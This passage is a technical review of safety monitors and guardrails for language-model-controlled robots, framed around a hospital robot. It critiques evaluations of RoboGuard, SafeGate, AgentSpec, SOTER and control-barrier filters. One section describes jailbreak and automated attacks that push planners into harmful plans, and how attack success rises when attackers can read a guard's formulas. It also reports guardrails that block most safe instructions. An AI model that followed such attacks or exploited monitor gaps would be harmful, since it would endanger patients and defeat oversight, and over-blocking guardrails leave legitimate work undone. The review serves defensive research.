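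The close match with 60% is also partly a coincidence. The watcher responds to people only when its detection probability exceeds 0.7, which happens only in the profile for spaces shared with people. About a quarter of the trials used that profile, and the watcher detected 24.8% of the people who came too close. Higher rates for force, speed, retries and outcomes happened to bring the average back to about 60%. When the researchers set the probability to 0.6 in every profile, the watcher did not respond to people at all, and the overall rate fell to 46.9%, below the 60% that the formula predicts.

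Ignoring people also seems to make another headline result look better. Qin and colleagues report that the share of violations after which the robot unsafely continued fell from 100% to 22.2%. But the watcher missed 38.7% of violations, so about a sixth of all violations were neither detected nor counted as unsafe continuations. The 22.2% probably leaves out robots that carried on beside a person because their profile ignored people. When Qin and colleagues varied the detection probability, detections and unsafe continuations added up to 79.6% of violations at every reported setting up to 0.6, and to 96.4% at 0.8 and 1.0, where the watcher responds to people. The difference of 16.8 percentage points almost exactly matches the one violation in six that involved a person.

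Qin and colleagues varied the detection probability from 0 to 1 to address the danger of circularity. Detection rose from 0% to 96.4%. They interpret this as a real trade-off, since a more sensitive monitor should also raise more false alarms, but they do not report the number of false alarms in this test. The highest sensitivity is best on the measures they do report, so the test does not show what a hospital would give up by choosing it.

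The comparison with AutoRT and RoboGuard has a similar problem. The imitations of these systems use the same checks before execution as the full system, so they get the same 96.2%, but they have no watcher, so their detection scores are zero. The paper reports very large effect sizes for the difference in detection, but these show only that a program with a watcher detects more than one without, and they would show this even if the watcher worked poorly on a real robot.

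The system's checks before an action took an average of 0.47 millionths of a second in the simulation. Qin and colleagues expect each message between programs on a physical robot to add 100 to 500 millionths of a second, which is still fast enough for most control loops. Neither figure includes the time a camera and a neural network need to recognise a patient.

### Recovery and the removal of components

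In the recovery trials, the researchers injected failed grasps, blocked paths, timeouts and perception mismatches. The full system could retry within a limit, call a dedicated recovery skill, return to an earlier safe state, or ask a person to take over. It recovered from 90.7% of failures, and every recovery complied with the rules. The version with safety checks inside each skill recovered from 58.0%, and about half of its recoveries complied.

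Rolling back to an earlier state succeeded in only 53.3% of cases. Rollback was unavailable for some skills, such as inspecting an area, because they make no physical change to reverse. When it was available, each attempt succeeded with a probability of 88% to 92% in the simulation. The average recovery took 0.17 seconds. A physical arm would often need longer just to move away from a person, so this average can't be used to estimate how long a hospital robot would block a corridor.

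The recovery rate barely depended on detection. Even with the detection probability at zero, the system recovered from 90.5% of failures, so the trials evidently passed failures to the recovery component whether or not the watcher had detected them. A robot in service can recover only from failures that it notices. If the measured detection and recovery rates applied to the same failures, it would recover from about 56% of them.

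Trials that remove one component at a time give more useful evidence. The researchers ran these trials separately, so the table's percentages for the complete system differ slightly from the figures above.

| Component removed | Unauthorized actions intercepted | Runtime violations detected | Failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2 | 58.5 | 93.0 |
| Admission check | 50.9 | 58.4 | 91.2 |
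| Rule check | 56.7 | 61.1 | 92.2 |
| Watcher | 97.2 | 0 | 89.9 |
| Recovery component | 97.2 | 57.8 | 31.1 |
| Human approval | 79.3 | 60.5 | 91.6 |

The admission check determines whether the robot may use a skill, while the rule check examines the specific request's speed, force and location. Removing either one let through more than 40% of unauthorized actions, so neither duplicates the other. Removing the watcher left the interception rate unchanged but eliminated detection, which confirms that the checks before an action can't detect a patient who arrives after they run. Without the recovery component, the system recovered about as often as a robot with no checks.

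The results show that the components do separate jobs and that the software connects them as intended. A hospital could use these results to decide which parts to include, but how well each part would perform depends on probabilities that someone still has to measure on a robot.

A separate trial of human approval has the same limit. The system blocked every risky request that lacked approval. Without the approval step, it blocked none of them. The simulation drew the approvals at random, so the trial does not show how well a nurse would decide.

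### SafeGate and commands that seem harmless

Qin and colleagues injected violations of rules that the monitor already had. Obi and colleagues studied SafeGate, which has to recognise hazardous commands that no existing rule covers.

SafeGate's language model checks the command, the room and the person for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards. Consequential hazards include a box left where someone may trip over it. The model estimates how severe each hazard is and whether the robot can prevent it, and lists relevant facts that are missing.

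The system then tries to match each hazard to a template that a person has written, based loosely on ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots. The gate applies its rules in a fixed order:

1. Reject the command if it involves a severe hazard that the robot cannot prevent.
2. Ask a question if nobody knows whether a severe hazard is preventable.
3. Wait for someone to write a new template if a hazard matches none.
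4. Ask a question if a critical fact is missing, or if the model is unsure about a critical hazard.
5. Otherwise, authorize the command.

After authorization, the matching templates supply the conditions for a *task safety contract*. For an order to bring a patient hot tea, a contract might require the cup to stay upright (an invariant), require the patient to be sitting up before the robot hands over the cup (a guard), and abort the task if someone reaches into the arm's path (an abort condition). The planner receives the contract in English, and the plan verifier and monitor receive it as formulas. If the planner cannot satisfy the contract within a set number of attempts, SafeGate rejects the command.

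Obi and colleagues tested the gate on a benchmark of 230 commands for assistance, navigation and object handling. They compared it with SELP, which constrains a plan while a language model writes it, with RoboGuard, and with two language models given only instructions to authorize, reject or ask. The table gives percentages.

| System | Safe commands authorized | Unsafe commands authorized | Ambiguous commands that led to a question |
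|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8 | 0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o | 51.8 | 0 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0 | 0 | 71.7 |
| SELP | 85.5 | 26.0 | Cannot ask |
| RoboGuard | 74.7 | 39.0 | Cannot ask |

SafeGate's main advantage over the two language models is that it authorizes far more safe commands. Like SafeGate, GPT-4o stopped all 100 unsafe commands, but it asked about almost half of the safe ones, and nurses would soon tire of answering unnecessary questions. SafeGate's lead over SELP on safe commands was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.109), so its clear advantage over SELP was in stopping unsafe commands.

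SafeGate asks fewer unnecessary questions, but its result on ambiguous commands is much weaker. The published percentages imply that it asked for more information on 13 of 46 such commands and decided the other 33 without asking. Obi and colleagues suggest that it could resolve some of these through its analysis, but they also describe asking for more information as the correct response to an ambiguous command. By that standard, plain GPT-4o did much better.

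Zero errors in 100 commands is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3% on similar commands, at 95% confidence. The rate could be higher on unfamiliar commands. Obi and colleagues wrote the first set of templates and contributed the benchmark, so its commands may involve the kinds of hazard the templates cover.

The benchmark ran only SafeGate's hazard analysis, template matching and gate, not its contract, plan verifier or monitor. The 0% figure is therefore evidence about command screening and does not show whether the monitor works.

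A second test used 30 scenarios in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms. Ten involved harmful combinations, ten had missing information, and in ten the task left a danger behind. SafeGate authorized none. SELP authorized four of the harmful combinations, all ten cases with missing information, and one case in which the task left a danger behind. RoboGuard authorized 28 of the 30.

All 30 scenarios were hazardous, so a robot that refused every command would have matched SafeGate's perfect score. The paper defines "crash rate" as the share of executed tasks that crash the simulator, but reports it as the share of hazardous tasks that each system authorized. SafeGate executed no tasks, so its crash rate as defined would be zero divided by zero. The results make sense only as authorization rates, which don't measure what the robot did afterwards.

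SELP's results still show how a check can fail. SELP derives its constraints from the words of the command. A command to bring someone a bottle contains no constraint that the robot could break, and the danger comes from something the command leaves out.

### Why RoboGuard's results disagree

RoboGuard authorized 39% of the unsafe commands in this benchmark, whereas its developers report that it let through fewer than 3% of unsafe plans in their main simulated tests with hostile instructions. Both studies ran RoboGuard with GPT-4o, so the language model probably doesn't explain the difference, but the tests differ in several other ways.

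The trials contain different hazards. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* tests RoboGuard against seven harmful behaviours, including blocking an emergency exit, knocking a shelf onto someone and colliding with a person. A robot that understands an order to do one of these things can usually recognise the harm. Obi and colleagues included commands whose danger is harder to recognise because it depends on a missing fact or a later consequence.

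The rules matter at least as much. RoboGuard's developers gave it three general rules, to respect privacy, avoid physically harming anyone and stay out of hazardous areas. A language model turns such rules into formulas for the robot's surroundings, and a program enforces them. The developers prove that this program always returns a plan that satisfies the formulas, so they attribute RoboGuard's remaining failures to formulas that the language model omitted or got wrong. The language model has to recognize, for example, that a hammer can be a weapon. Obi and colleagues say only that the constraint-based systems used sets of constraints written in advance. If those constraints did not cover spills or unknown medicines, RoboGuard would authorize the commands even when working as designed.

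The studies also count different events. RoboGuard checks proposed plans and checks again as the robot's map changes. In one physical test, RoboGuard's developers ordered a robot to find a person and collide with them. RoboGuard let the robot start exploring because its map showed no people yet, then added a rule against the collision once a person appeared. A benchmark that scores the first decision on a command would probably count this as a failure, although the robot never endangered anyone.

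The imitation of RoboGuard that Qin and colleagues tested scored zero for runtime detection, but it is a poor guide to the original because it does not write new rules when a person appears, which is one of RoboGuard's main features. It repeats the checks before execution with force and speed limits that are 10% to 15% stricter. Even the original needs an accurate map, so it would still miss a patient whom the robot's mapping software had not detected.

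All three studies come from developers with their own system to promote. RoboGuard's developers chose hazards and rules that suited its design, and its competitors chose tests that included features it lacks. These choices don't make the results false, but the results can't be used to predict how RoboGuard would perform in the hospital. The 39% suggests that three general rules, or a short list of constraints, may not cover everyday hazards. To settle the disagreement, an independent group would have to give the original software and SafeGate the same written rules and test both on both sets of tasks.

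### Rules written for known household hazards

A monitor can be much more effective when people write rules for specific hazards. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response, which can be to stop, ask the user, carry out a predefined action, or have a language model reconsider the plan.

In one test, a simulated robot is instructed to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. The action "pour" triggers the rule that prevents this. The rule checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants, and stops the robot if it is not. The monitor lets the robot find the mug, fill it, pick it up and find the laptop, since none of these steps breaks the rule. It intervenes only before the pour, so the robot is left holding a full mug near the laptop.

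The tasks came from SafeAgentBench, a collection of hazardous household instructions with safe counterparts. Without the rules, the robot completed 78.57% of instructions that would break or drop something, 68.75% of those that would damage property and 28.57% of those that would create a fire hazard. With the rules, it completed no hazardous instructions in any of the ten categories, one of which had already been at zero. Completion of safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.

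Wang and colleagues wrote these rules by hand from detailed descriptions of the risks. Twelve rules covered 250 hazardous cases, and the pouring rule alone stopped 96. This shows that a few rules can cover many variations of a known hazard with little loss of useful work. It is weak evidence about unforeseen hazards, because the rule writers knew the kinds of risk in the test beforehand. A list of permitted targets also needs maintenance, because the monitor will stop the robot from filling a new type of cup until someone adds it to the list.

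Rules written by a language model give a better idea of how this approach handles unseen cases. The researchers summarised the dataset's hazards in ten guidelines, gave OpenAI's o1 model 10% of the cases as examples, and tested its rules on the rest. They report a precision of 95.56% (the share of stopped tasks that were really hazardous) and a recall of 70.96% (the share of hazardous tasks that the rules stopped). However, the paper also describes 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped, which contradicts the reported recall. If the 70.96% figure is correct, the rules missed about 29% of hazardous tasks.

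The errors resemble those in translated laboratory rules. One rule about misplacing a lighted candle failed to check whether the robot was holding one. Another did not classify a kettle full of wine as unsafe to heat. A vague guideline about pouring produced a rule that banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant. The first two errors cause missed violations, and the third causes false blocks.

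Checking a condition took 1.11 milliseconds on average, while the average run lasted 9.82 seconds. The checking time excludes the time needed to identify real objects.

### Benchmarks of hazardous household tasks

SafeAgentBench tests planners rather than monitors, but its results show how many hazardous actions a monitor might have to stop. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), the benchmark contains 750 tasks, 450 of them hazardous. In the original 2024 tests, planners rejected only 5% to 10% of hazardous instructions, and the worst planner completed 69% of the detailed hazardous tasks. These planners are now old. The review also reports that in AGENTSAFE, a 2025 benchmark with 1,350 hazardous tasks, even models that perceived the scene well rejected almost none of the hazardous instructions.

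In many of these tasks, the instruction itself asks for something harmful, and a gate could catch it before the robot moves. IS-Bench, also from 2025, tests something closer to a monitor's job. Its 161 household scenarios contain 388 hazards that arise during ordinary tasks. For example, the robot may have to pour tea near a power strip, cook tofu with a blanket close by, or clean a countertop that has a wine glass on it. The planner has to deal with the hazard at the right moment and still complete the task. Prompting the planner to reason about safety made it safer but lowered its completion rate.

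IS-Bench represents hazards as conditions that a program can check and divides safety goals into two kinds. *EMBGuard* (2026) explains that a process goal constrains the state before an action, while a termination goal applies only to the final state. Moving the power strip before pouring is a process goal, much like scanning a badge before opening the cabinet. A termination goal can require the robot to turn off the stove before it finishes, much like rule D.

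A monitor can score well on process goals and still leave a hazard when the task ends. *EMBGuard*, which trains a guardrail to judge actions before they run, uses only the 59 IS-Bench tasks with process goals. Its IS-Bench results therefore cover steps in the wrong order and unsafe conditions before an action, but not a stove left on at the end. Scoring safety or completion alone can also hide failures. *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (2026) counts an IS-Bench run as safely successful only if it meets both the task goal and the safety goal. A robot cannot raise its score on this measure by standing still, though it could in the 30 scenarios used to test SafeGate.

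*HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) addresses the sensing problem more directly by testing whether vision-language models can detect a household robot's unsafe actions. It describes safety monitoring in complex homes as underdeveloped. In the similarly named *HomeSafeBench* (2025), a robot explores a home to find hazards that are already there. A model that is good at spotting a loose cable during an inspection may still fail to detect in time that the robot's arm is about to pull it.

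The 2026 review finds that benchmarks for robots and other embodied agents still mostly use household simulators. Their hazards include stoves, power strips and falling glasses, but a hospital also needs tests with badge scans, isolation rooms and patients who walk into the robot's path.

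## Tests with hostile instructions

*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) documents that crafted instructions can lead a language-model planner to propose harmful plans. These instructions test a monitor differently from accidental errors, which are rare and unrelated to the monitor's weaknesses. If the hospital's planner mistakenly routes the robot through the isolation room once in 1,000 errands, and the monitor misses 5% of such plans, the robot enters the room about once in 20,000 errands. A hostile user can ask for the forbidden route every time and keep trying until the planner produces a plan that the monitor misses.

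If a monitor uses a language model that reads the user's request, text that misleads the planner may mislead the monitor too. RoboGuard, presented in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, avoids this by not showing the user's text to the model that writes its formulas.

### How RoboGuard checks a plan

RoboGuard works in six steps:

1. Before the robot starts work, a designer writes general rules in English and lists the robot's functions, such as "goto" for driving to a place.
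2. As the robot works, its mapping software maintains a graph of places and objects. The links show which places connect and where the robot can reach each object.
3. A separate language model, the guard, receives the rules, the functions and the graph, but never the user's text. It reasons through the rules one at a time and writes LTL formulas about actions in this particular map.
4. An ordinary program joins the formulas with "and" and turns the result, φ_safe, into an automaton.
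5. The program runs the proposed plan through the automaton, one action at a time. If the plan ends in an accepting state, the robot may carry it out.
6. When the map changes, the guard writes new formulas and the program checks the plan again.

In the hospital, a general rule about hazardous areas could become G ¬goto(isolation_room). A plan to drive to the corridor, then the isolation room, then room 12 would fail at its second action. But the guard is instructed not to infer much from generic names such as "ground_1", so it has no basis for writing the formula if the mapping software has given the isolation room such a name.

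The formulas refer to actions, not to speeds or positions, so RoboGuard as tested could not express rule C. The same limit weakens some rules that it can express. To stop the robot from blocking a place, the prompt gives the suggested formula G (goto(a) → F ¬goto(a)), which means that after driving to *a* the robot must eventually do something else. A robot that drives to a fire exit and then inspects the door satisfies this formula while still blocking the exit.

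Because the guard doesn't receive the user's text, it rejects any plan that the formulas forbid, however the user worded the request. But it also has no information about the user's purpose. Fetching a hammer to hang a picture and fetching one to hurt somebody can produce the same plan, so the guard has to allow both or forbid both. Safety rules also don't establish what the user has permission to request. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) point out in *AuthGuard-R* that a physically harmless action, such as delivering a package to the wrong room, can pass a safety check even if nobody authorised it.

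### What the theorem guarantees

According to the paper, RoboGuard returns a plan that "maximally follows" the planner's proposal while obeying the safety formulas, but the printed algorithm returns the proposed plan only if it passes. Otherwise it returns φ_safe, which is a formula and not a plan. If the user asks the robot to inspect three rooms, one of them forbidden, the algorithm returns "never enter the forbidden room", which the robot can satisfy by standing still. The proof cites an earlier method for planning under conflicting requirements and relies on its guarantee that the result will follow the proposal where possible, but the algorithm contains no step that searches for such a plan.

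The theorem guarantees that the result is always safe "as determined by" φ_safe, whatever the planner proposes. If the guard fails to detect any hazards and generates no formulas, every plan passes and the theorem still holds. The developers acknowledge that safety depends on whether the formulas match what the designer would consider safe in that setting.

### Results in simulation

The developers tested seven harmful behaviours, including secretly watching someone and entering a hazardous area, in addition to those described earlier. They worded each in ten ways and ran the 70 prompts on small indoor, large indoor and outdoor maps, giving 210 runs for each kind of attack. They used maps from a real robot and randomly added and removed places and objects. Both the planner and the guard used GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the harmful behaviour got through.

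| Hostile prompts | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Fixed template | 82.3 | 0.9 |
| Automated attack on the planner | 92.3 | 2.3 |
| Automated attack, with RoboGuard's decisions visible | – | 2.5 |
| The same, with the map also visible | – | 2.9 |
| The same, with the guard's formulas visible | – | 3.8 |
| The same, with the map and formulas visible | – | 5.2 |

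The planner completed all the safe tasks with or without RoboGuard. It also refused nearly all plain harmful requests by itself, so RoboGuard's benefit was visible only against the stronger attacks.

The rise from 2.3% to 5.2% is a rise from about five runs to eleven out of 210, which could be due to chance. But the rate rose as the attacker gained more access, as one would expect if attackers can exploit gaps in the formulas once they can read them. The attacks were also short, taking 15 queries to a language model, compared with one for each check by the guard. The developers present this as an extra burden on attackers, but 15 queries would hardly deter a determined attacker, and a longer attack might succeed more often.

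In another test, on maps of the office building, the automated attack succeeded in 4.3% of runs when the guard reasoned step by step before writing its formulas. Without this reasoning, the rate rose to 12.8% because the guard omitted some formulas and got others wrong. Making its output more random as well raised the rate to 25.7%, although the same randomness had no effect when the guard reasoned first. The same program enforced the formulas in every version, so the differences came entirely from grounding.

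The developers also changed the rules to suit other jobs. A disaster-response robot had no privacy rule but had to stay out of rescuers' way, while a construction-site robot could enter hazardous areas. The attack succeeded in 97.5% of these cases without RoboGuard and in 2.5% with it. A designer can therefore adapt RoboGuard by editing a few English sentences, at least when the new rules are as simple as these.

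### The wheeled robot and its map

The developers then installed RoboGuard on a Clearpath Jackal, a small four-wheeled robot that built its map from a camera and a laser scanner as it drove. They used 35 harmful prompts, five for each behaviour, and ten safe ones. Without RoboGuard, the automated attack succeeded with all 35 harmful prompts. RoboGuard reduced that to zero, and the robot still completed every safe task.

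RoboGuard's developers attribute its better result in the physical test to the harder situations they could create in simulation, but the small sample is enough to explain the difference. Zero failures in 35 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%, so the physical test agrees with the simulated results but does not show that RoboGuard is more reliable on a real robot.

RoboGuard still depends on an accurate map even when the user's text is kept away from the guard, because the guard uses whatever the mapping software reports. The developers warn that a badly compromised map would cause safety failures.

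### Later tests by other groups

Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, repeated the test with the 70 prompts. The harmful behaviour got through RoboGuard for four prompts (5.7%). The rate rose to 10% when the attacker could see the guard's internal state, and also when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite replaced GPT-4o. These rates are higher than the developers' own, but with only 70 prompts the differences could be due to chance. Without protection the rate was 98.6%, so the re-run confirms that RoboGuard stops most attacks of this kind.

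RoboGuard did much worse on 97 longer household instructions, most of which combined harmless jobs with one harmful step. A response counted as correct only if the robot completed all the harmless jobs and left out the harmful one, or refused an instruction that was entirely harmful. RoboGuard handled 16.5% of the instructions correctly and allowed the harmful outcome in 9.3%. It accepted or rejected each plan as a whole, as in its published algorithm, so rejecting a harmful step usually meant losing the harmless jobs too.

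Taheri and colleagues traced every harmful plan that RoboGuard accepted to an incorrect formula. When one instruction included leaving an oven on with its door open, the guard generated G ¬switchoff(oven), which forbids the robot to turn the oven off. Another formula required the robot to put a safety device where the attacker wanted it. There is no obvious reason why a guard that receives only general rules and a map would turn the attacker's goal into a requirement. The user's text may therefore have reached the guard in this re-run. If so, the results on household instructions would not measure RoboGuard's original design.

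The same paper presents a competing system, RuleGraph, which handled 83.5% of the household instructions correctly and prevented all the harmful outcomes. Its language models read the instruction, divide it into parts, judge each part and plan only for the harmless ones. This preserves more useful work than RoboGuard, but it exposes the models to the hostile text. RuleGraph also relies on a language model to judge whether a plan obeys the rules, so it has no equivalent of RoboGuard's theorem.

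*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares six guardrails without proposing one of its own. The tests used 300 hazardous and 300 safe instructions from SafeAgentBench in a household simulator, with five kinds of attack applied to the hazardous ones. The table shows four of the guardrails. Harm is the percentage of hostile runs that ended in the harmful outcome. Llama Guard 3 Vision is a trained safety classifier, used here as a gate that reads the user's text.

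| Guardrail | Harm, GPT-4o planner | Harm, DeepSeek-V3.2 planner | Safe instructions blocked, DeepSeek-V3.2 planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 41.9 | – |
| AgentSpec | 35.6 | 31.6 | 3.7 |
| RoboGuard | 23.9 | 23.7 | 3.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, text only | 20.1 | 17.7 | 2.7 |
| RoboSafe | 5.8 | 15.1 | 74.9 |

RoboGuard halved the harm with the GPT-4o planner, a much smaller effect than in its developers' tests. The hazards included fires, electric shocks and poisoning in homes, whereas the developers had tested a robot that mostly drives around and inspects things. AgentSpec also did much worse than in its developers' test, where hand-written rules stopped every hazardous task.

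With the GPT-4o planner, RoboGuard did not intervene in 82% of hostile runs. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rate of harm to RoboGuard's requests for new plans. But such a request is an intervention, and interventions in 18% of runs cannot prevent harm in 24% of runs. The study may have recorded no intervention in some runs where RoboGuard rejected a plan and then accepted its replacement. The harm rate is therefore safer to rely on than the intervention rate.

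Across the five attacks, RoboGuard did not intervene in 78% to 87% of runs, while the text-only gate did not intervene in 15% to 67%. The wording of an attack thus made little difference to how often RoboGuard intervened, which supports one benefit of separating the guard from the user's text. However, RoboGuard still missed most of the hazards that the gate caught.

RoboGuard's processing added an average of 7.6 seconds per safe task. The hospital could avoid part of this delay by preparing the formulas before anyone gives an instruction, since the guard doesn't need the user's text to prepare them. It couldn't prepare formulas in advance for a patient who has just appeared on the map. At 1 m/s, the robot would travel 7.6 metres before a new formula was ready, so it would need a faster check to obey rule C.

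RoboSafe, which checks each low-level action just before it runs, prevented the most harm, but with the GPT-4o planner it also blocked 91% of safe instructions. *RoboSafe* (2025) had reported similarly strong protection, with 4% to 6.3% of hostile instructions succeeding against three planners. But it also reported that about 90% of safe tasks succeeded in one configuration, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check actions. RoboSafe's rate of false blocks may therefore depend heavily on the model and settings.

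In *RoboJailBench*, Yeke, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested RoboGuard with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model built for robots. They used four kinds of attack and six datasets that pair each image with one harmful and one harmless instruction. RoboGuard raised the average rejection rate for harmful instructions from about 59% to 65%, with each dataset weighted equally. Adding a safety prompt to the model worked about as well. RoboGuard helped most against the automated attack that RoboGuard's developers had used, cutting its success rate from 81% to 31% on one dataset. It made no difference against another attack on any of the six datasets.

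The model accepted every harmless instruction with RoboGuard, compared with 89% to 98% without it. A check that can only refuse plans cannot make a model accept more instructions, so some other part of the setup must have changed. The model answered only "okay" or "deny" to a single image, so the test did not measure how RoboGuard responds as a robot moves and its map grows.

According to Yeke and colleagues, the gains are modest partly because RoboGuard checks a list of function calls, and words such as "boiling" or "violently" can disappear when the planner turns an instruction into that list. An order to hand a patient a cup violently may then produce the same plan as an order to hand it over gently. To tell the two apart, a monitor would need functions that specify force and speed, or sensors that measure them during the movement. Missing information also led RoboGuard to authorise hazards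 in the SafeGate benchmark, and keeping the guard away from hostile text does not supply that information in either case.

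## Experiments on physical robots

Most simulators supply the true position of every object and carry out a command as soon as it arrives. On a physical robot, a camera may fail to detect a glass door, and the computer takes time to process each image. A heavy robot also keeps rolling after it receives a command to stop. If it knocks over a vial, researchers can't reset the scene as they could in a simulator.

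Irreversible actions also limit what researchers can test. *HazardArena* (2026), which studies whether learned controllers carry out dangerous instructions, used a physical arm with 3D-printed or ordinary household objects and removed the real hazards. Such trials can show whether an arm starts a dangerous movement, but not how much harm the movement would cause.

### Switching to a verified controller

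The Simplex architecture has three parts. An *advanced controller* does the job quickly, but nobody has proved it safe. A *safe controller* is slower, but its designers have verified that it keeps the robot inside a safe region. A *decision module* checks the robot's state at fixed intervals and selects which controller drives the motors.

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, present a programming language for building such systems. Their decision module runs every Δ seconds and follows two rules:

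- If the advanced controller is in charge and some sequence of commands could take the robot out of the safe region within 2Δ, switch to the safe controller.
- If the safe controller is in charge and the robot has reached a smaller, safer region, switch back.

The module checks 2Δ ahead so that the safe controller runs at least once before the robot can leave the safe region. The check covers every possible command, so the proof assumes only that the advanced controller's outputs fall within a known range. No command can take the robot from the smaller region out of the safe region within 2Δ, so the module doesn't switch back to the safe controller immediately after returning control to the advanced one.

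Suppose the hospital robot drives toward the isolation room at its top speed of 1 m/s and can brake at 0.5 m/s², so it needs 1 m to stop. If the decision module runs twice a second, the robot can travel another metre in two periods (2Δ), so the module has to switch to the safe controller 2 m before the threshold. If the module runs ten times a second, 1.2 m is enough. The safe controller therefore drives more of the route when the decision module runs less often.

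Desai and colleagues applied the design to a surveillance drone whose open-source autopilot, PX4, sometimes overshot corners and hit obstacles. A circuit took 10 seconds with the autopilot alone, 24 with only the safe controller and 14 with switching between the two. The paper does not state whether these flights were real or simulated.

In the long test, which was simulated, the drone flew about 1,505 km over 104 hours and switched to a safe controller 109 times to avoid a potential failure. The advanced controllers were in control more than 96% of the time. The drone still crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. In each crash, the decision module had switched correctly, but the operating system did not run the safe controller in time. The proof assumes that every program runs on schedule, which ordinary operating systems don't guarantee. Desai and colleagues expect a real-time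 operating system to prevent such crashes, but they left that test for later.

The paper also reports flights of a real 3DR Iris drone, but it gives no flight hours or counts of switches or failures for them and refers readers to videos. These flights show that the software can run on a real drone, but all the evidence about how often it fails comes from simulation. The simulated conditions were easy, with no wind and fixed obstacles that were known in advance.

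A robot with several rules may also need several safe controllers. In a simulated delivery task with two robots, *SOTER on ROS* (2020) ranks the controller for avoiding collisions first, then the one for staying inside the permitted area, then the one for reaching the charger. The ranking determines which controller runs when several monitors detect danger. It does not ensure that the chosen controller obeys the other rules, so a robot that waits for another to pass may run out of battery.

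### Correcting a command with a control barrier function

A control filter can also leave the original controller in charge and change only its unsafe commands. The filter needs a function h of the robot's state that is positive inside the safe region, zero on its edge and negative outside. Given a proposed command u_cmd, it sends the motors the command u that solves

minimise ‖u − u_cmd‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

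The first part keeps the new command as close as possible to the proposed one. The condition limits how fast h may fall. It lets h fall quickly far from the edge, where h is large, but not at all on the edge, where h is zero. The constant α determines how late the filter intervenes.

For rule A, h is the robot's distance in metres from the threshold of the isolation room, and u is its speed toward the threshold. Then dh/dt = −u, and the condition becomes u ≤ αh. With α = 0.5 per second and a planner that keeps requesting 1 m/s, the filter does the following.

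| Distance to the threshold | Highest permitted speed | Speed sent to the motors |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 2.0 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.4 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

If the robot starts two metres from the boundary, its distance after t seconds is 2e^(−0.5t) metres. It is 0.74 m away after two seconds and about 1 cm away after ten, and in the model it never crosses the boundary. If the planner turns the robot around, h rises and the filter leaves the planner's commands unchanged.

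This calculation assumes that the robot adopts each new speed immediately. To follow the falling limit, a real robot has to brake at αu, which is 0.5 m/s² at the start and just within the hospital robot's braking ability. With α = 1, the filter would not act until the robot was 1 m away, and would then require 1 m/s², twice what the brakes can deliver. At full braking, the robot would stop exactly at the threshold, and with a delay of 0.2 seconds it would stop 20 cm into the room. Designers therefore have to choose α to suit the brakes and the floor, or include acceleration in the model.

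### Which hospital rules a filter can enforce

Rule A suits a filter because it concerns a fixed area on the map. Rule C limits speed near people, so h has to include the robot's speed v as well as its distance d from the nearest person. Outside 1.5 m, one workable choice is

h = 0.3 + 0.5(d − 1.5) − v,

and inside 1.5 m, h = 0.3 − v. The filter now corrects the robot's acceleration. It permits 1.0 m/s at 2.9 m from a stationary person, 0.6 m/s at 2.1 m and 0.3 m/s at 1.5 m. The robot starts slowing earlier than in the braking calculation for rule C because it brakes less hard as its speed falls. It still cannot prevent a breach when a patient steps out of a doorway just ahead.

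Enforcing Rule B requires memory. If two robots stand in the same position beside identical cabinets, and a nurse has scanned her badge at only one cabinet, a function of position and speed has the same value for both robots. The filter would therefore treat them alike. A monitor can keep track of whether the badge has been scanned. Until the scan, it makes the filter keep the gripper away from the cabinet's handle, and afterwards it removes that restriction.

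*MANIGUARD* compiles rules of this kind, such as that a robot arm must close a jar's lid before carrying the jar, into monitors. Its monitor rejects a trace only when no continuation could satisfy the rule, so strong and weak "until" produce the same monitor. The difference matters only if the monitor also checks whether the rule holds when the task ends, as Safety Chip does.

For rule D, a filter can keep the robot in the pharmacy while the cabinet is open, but it cannot make the robot close the door, because standing still also satisfies the condition on h.

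### Restrictions that a language model chooses

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to identify unsafe regions and a barrier filter to keep the arm out of them. A filter that only prevents collisions would let an arm carry a full cup of water over a laptop, since the space above the laptop is empty.

Before the arm moves, the system builds a three-dimensional map from 50 to 200 images with depth readings and labels the objects in it. It then asks GPT-4o about each object in turn, given what the arm is holding. The answers produce three kinds of restriction:

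- *Places.* The cup must not pass above the laptop. The system fits a smooth closed surface around the laptop and the space over it, and h is positive outside that surface.
- *Caution.* The arm must approach some objects slowly. In one demonstration, the permitted rate of approach fell from h² to h²/4.
- *Orientation.* The arm should keep the cup upright.

The filter treats orientation as a preference, so it may tilt the cup if the other restrictions require it. The barrier proof therefore covers the region above the laptop but not spills from tilting.

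The researchers tested the filter on a seven-jointed Franka arm while a person steered it remotely. They recorded 40 movements for each of three versions, five for each of eight combinations of scene and held object. The table gives the average percentage of time steps in which the arm broke a restriction in the scene with a laptop and books.

| Held object | No filter | Collision filter only | Full filter |
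|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Lit candle | 65.2 | 51.3 | 0 |
| Cup of water | 59.4 | 41.9 | 0 |

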